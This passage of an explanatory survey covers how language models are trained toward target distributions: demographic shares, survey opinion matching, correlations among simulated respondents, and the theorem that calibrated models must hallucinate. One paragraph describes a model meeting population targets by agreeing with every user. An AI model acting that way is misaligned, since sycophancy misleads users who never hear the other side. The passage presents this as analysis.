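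Labelling outputs by hand is sometimes more precise than correcting a classifier's count with the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when each method is more precise, assuming the classifier can label unlimited outputs for free. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the corrected count to have any advantage. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough for correction to help, though GPT-4.1-mini qualified on an easier benchmark. By their formula, the hypothetical biography classifier would qualify at a true share of 50%, but at 2.8% its corrected estimate would have about 2.5 times the variance of an estimate from hand labelling alone.

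The safest check on a calibrated model is therefore to label a fresh random sample of its outputs. Labelling 400 biographies would tell the developer the true share to within about four percentage points, easily enough to distinguish 17% from 53%. This requires no assumption about how the classifier's errors have changed, and 400 labels are few compared with the roughly 100,000 stories Smith and colleagues used in training.

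Discovering the problem doesn't fix it, because even if the developer tilted the model until the classifier flagged every biography, only 34% would be about women. With a better classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of men's biographies instead of 5%, the developer could reach a true share of 50% by setting the target at 69% flagged. Building that classifier would probably require more labels on individual biographies, especially men's biographies that the first classifier mistook for women's.

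## Where do the target numbers come from?

A developer can use a better classifier to measure what share of a model's lawyers are women, but not to decide what the share should be. In Gemma's stories, 18% of lawyers are women. Raising that to 41%, the share among American attorneys in 2024, means multiplying the odds that a lawyer is a woman by 3.2. Raising it to 50%, as Smith and colleagues chose to do, means multiplying the odds by 4.6. The training methods work the same way for either target.

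### Equal shares, statistics and natural data

A target of 41% matches the actual share of lawyers who are women, and anyone can check it. It suits a model that must represent a real population, or a reader who wants an accurate picture of the profession. But the figure comes from one country in one year, and many stories don't specify a country or a year. It also counts people who chose their careers decades ago, so a developer who copies it repeats the effects of whatever kept women out of law at the time.

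Equal shares need no data and never go out of date. A child who reads many such stories won't learn from them that lawyers are usually men. But the same rule makes half the nurses in them men, which misleads anyone who takes the stories as a description of the real workforce. The shares also depend on how the developer groups people. An image model balanced over four racial categories shows 25% of each, but splitting one category in two would change every target to 20%.

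*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) allows for targets based on human data and targets based on an ideal such as fairness. Jiang and colleagues did the same for occupations.

The targets for proteins and antibiotics came from natural or known examples. Few people have a moral view about the right proportion of helices, and natural proteins show which proportions work. But a collection of examples contains only what people have found and recorded, and a designer looking for something new may not want to match its proportions.

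Opinion surveys supply targets for questions that have no correct answer. When Pew Research Center asked Americans how much priority the government should give to spending more on education, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% opposed it. A model that always gives the most popular answer misrepresents almost half of the population.

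### Answering as a population would

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen group of people does. They distinguish this from presenting all reasonable views in one response and from adopting a particular viewpoint on request. They recommend distributional pluralism for simulating a population or testing a survey before giving it to real people.

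Each survey question is a prompt c, each answer option has a feature that is 1 when the model chooses it, and the survey percentages are the targets h*(c). If the model can only choose from the listed options, these constraints fix its entire distribution for that question, which few other aggregate constraints do.

The developer still has to choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general chatbot should reproduce, and *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, experts and historically marginalised groups as candidates. Matching a population also means repeating its harmful opinions as often as its members hold them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, but someone must then decide what is reasonable. They add that random variation is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

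A model can even match a population's views by agreeing with every user. Suppose 60% of users favour a policy and say so when they ask about it, while the rest say they oppose it. Such a model supports the policy in 60% of its answers, the same share as in the population, but no user ever hears the other side. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects more generally that people experience a model's answers to their own stated views, not its average across users.

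### How closely can models match surveys?

Sorensen and colleagues thought training on survey data was promising but did not know whether it would work for new questions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners or Democrats. The training data contained only the percentage of each group that chose each answer, not individual answers. Training minimised the KL divergence from those percentages to the model's probabilities for the answer options.

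The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers. On this measure, "somewhat likely" is a smaller mistake than "very unlikely" when the right answer is "very likely". The test questions came from Pew surveys on other topics and from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

| Source of answers | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
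| Every option equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B with its best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training closed between 40% and 50% of the gap between the prompted model and the human respondents. A smaller model improved almost as much for age groups missing from its training data as for groups included in it. More data would probably help, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate from their results with smaller training sets that 25 times as much data would reduce the gap for another model, Mistral-7B, from 0.096 to about 0.07.

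Survey response distributions are harder to predict for new questions than for new populations. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on the World Values Survey, using 46 countries and 150 questions. On a similarity measure where 1 means two distributions are identical, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 to 0.89 for new countries on questions seen in training, but about 0.78 on new questions, whether or not the country was new.

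Much of the improvement depended little on the country in the prompt. Averaged over all the tests, training raised the model's score from 0.613 to 0.823. When the researchers replaced the country with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.786. It had mainly learned how people in general answer such questions. All the models' predictions also varied less between countries than the real answers did. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) likewise found that survey training narrowed the range of answers, and even the best trained model's answers had only half the spread of human answers.

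Jo found that free-form answers are much harder to match than multiple-choice ones. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model reduced its average Wasserstein distance on new multiple-choice Pew questions from about 0.22 to 0.13. Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people questions such as what people read besides books. On new questions from the show, the total variation distance fell only from 0.74 to 0.67, and for a fifth of them the model produced none of the answers people had given. The *Family Feud* training also damaged the model's creative ability, which the constraints did not cover.

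### What separate questions leave open

Matching the percentages for each question separately doesn't determine which answers belong to the same person. If 60% of people agree with statement A and 60% with statement B, the share agreeing with both can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It is 20% if everyone who rejects one statement accepts the other, and 60% if the same people accept both. If the answers are unrelated, it is 36%. With a third statement that 60% agree with, the share agreeing with all three can be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

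This matters whenever someone uses several answers together, for example to estimate how many voters want both lower taxes and higher spending. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) compared two ways of making a small model imitate ten groups in the World Values Survey. One version was fine-tuned on each group's Reddit posts, and the other was prompted with a description of the group. The fine-tuned version matched individual questions better. The prompted version came closer to the human correlations between questions, but neither came very close. On a scale where two halves of the human data scored 0.999, the prompted version scored 0.158 and the fine-tuned one 0.090.

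These correlations compare the average answers of groups, so Robinson's warning applies to them. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) proves that shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group leaves Williams and colleagues' score unchanged. With many small groups from the same survey, a program that drew every answer independently scored 0.994, compared with 0.995 for real people. A high score therefore doesn't show that the simulated individuals are realistic, though a low score does reveal a problem.

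Kumagae and Kaneko compared complete sets of 100 answers instead. For each real respondent, they found the most similar simulated one and measured the distance between them. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile for real respondents compared with each other. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people match the real respondents as well as another human sample would.

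| Simulated respondents | World Values Survey | American election study |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, corrected to match each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Pairwise correlations matched as well | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The correction helped, but the models still did worse than a simple statistical program that also matched the correlations between pairs of questions. The two programs in the last rows had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people used for the comparison.

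### Too consistent or too random

Language models tend to exaggerate how strongly people's opinions are correlated. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, sex, race, education and politics of real Americans and asked how those people would answer survey questions. In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the human data, and political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation.

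Correcting the overall percentages reduced the excess only slightly. In one survey, it fell from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human level for a Qwen model and from 2.80 to 2.43 times for a Gemma model.

A developer could add the correlations as further constraints, but a model can meet those in the wrong way too, because random answers weaken every correlation. Bang and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature, asking for diverse views or adding life stories reduced the correlations mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. Real people who answered the same questions again ten days later gave mostly the same answers. With these changes, the Qwen model's simulated people reached only 33–59% of the human level of consistency.

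Bang and colleagues' alternative gives each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some lasting disagreements with their party. These disagreements are more common among people who follow politics less. The method then matches the percentages within each party. When the simulated people were nearly as consistent as real people, the error in the correlations was 1.68. The error between two human samples was 1.10, and the other methods had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 when the researchers made them equally consistent. The method creates the simulated people without using individual answers, but Bang and colleagues used individual answers from half of one survey to choose its settings.

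*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When researchers told models which values each simulated person held, the correlations between values closely followed the human pattern. The two findings are compatible because the study compared which values go together, and a model can get that pattern right while making all the correlations too strong.

### Learning the combinations from people

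Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained one model to predict the percentages for each question and another to fill in complete questionnaires. Their method, FR-LLM, generates many questionnaires with the second model, then applies an exponential tilt to whole questionnaires so that together they match the first model's percentages.

Suppose 40% of the second model's simulated people agree with both A and B, 40% agree with neither, 10% agree with only A, and 10% agree with only B. Support for each statement is then 50%. Tilting the distribution to give each statement 60% support raises the share agreeing with both to 50%. If answers to A and B had been unrelated, tilting to the same targets would have given 36%. The two 60% targets allow any share from 20% to 60%, and the questionnaires determine where in that range it falls.

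Huang and colleagues tested this on the European Social Survey. The table gives a Qwen model's errors for new questions in new countries. The middle column compares complete combinations of answers to related questions. The last column is the average error in Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer such questions.

| Method | Single questions | Combinations | Cronbach's alpha |
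|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| Trained on separate questions | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 |
| Trained to answer in sequence | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| FR-LLM | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 |

Training on separate questions halved the error for single questions but left alpha badly wrong. FR-LLM kept the lower error and did better on combinations. Its constraints correct the proportions, but it learned the combinations from about 28,000 individual questionnaires. In another test, 1,000 questionnaires were enough for a clear improvement over training on separate questions.

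Transport planners have long combined the two kinds of data in a similar way. They take a small household survey and use iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts the weight of each record until the totals match a census or another published source. Reweighting cannot add kinds of household that are missing from the survey. *SemaPop* instead trains a generator on survey records. Alongside its term for population-level shares, it uses written descriptions to steer the generator towards particular kinds of people. The paper reports a closer match to both the joint distributions and the separate shares.

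### When matching the text means stating falsehoods

A target taken from human data can also conflict with the truth. A language model learns to predict text, so its natural target is how often people write each statement. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a model that meets this target has to make some things up.

Their example is what a particular person ate for lunch, where and on which day. No rule determines such facts, so a model can learn only those in its training data. If half of the training data's statements about lunches report a fact that appears there exactly once, then about half of the lunches in new text will be missing from the training data, according to the Good–Turing estimate (1953).

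Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. A calibrated model must therefore assign about half of its probability to lunches that are not in its training data. The data doesn't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

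With n training documents, the share of false statements is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

M − (miscalibration) − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. With M = 0.5, a million documents, a million falsehoods for every fact and perfect calibration, at least 49% of the statements are false.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document states at most one fact, that the model generates text without a prompt and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. It doesn't apply to facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. It also doesn't show that a model must make false statements about facts that appear many times in the data, such as the titles of well-known articles, so Kalai and Vempala attribute invented references to other causes.

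A model can avoid the problem by repeating only statements from its training data. It then makes no false statements about lunch, but it is badly calibrated because it assigns zero probability to half of what people will write. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes deliberately making a model less calibrated in this way to reduce false statements. A model that represented every lunch correctly could be both calibrated and truthful, but the training data don't contain enough information to learn one.

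The same paper describes a 2025 extension of the theorem, which relates a model's share of false statements to its error rate on an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. The share of false statements is at least twice that error rate, minus terms for calibration. If a model misjudges 10% of statements, the lower bound is about 20% before subtracting those terms.

Saying "I don't know" would avoid many of these errors, but common ways of grading discourage it. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If it loses three points, the chance must be above 75%. The developer has to choose this penalty too, based on how much harm a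 wrong answer does.
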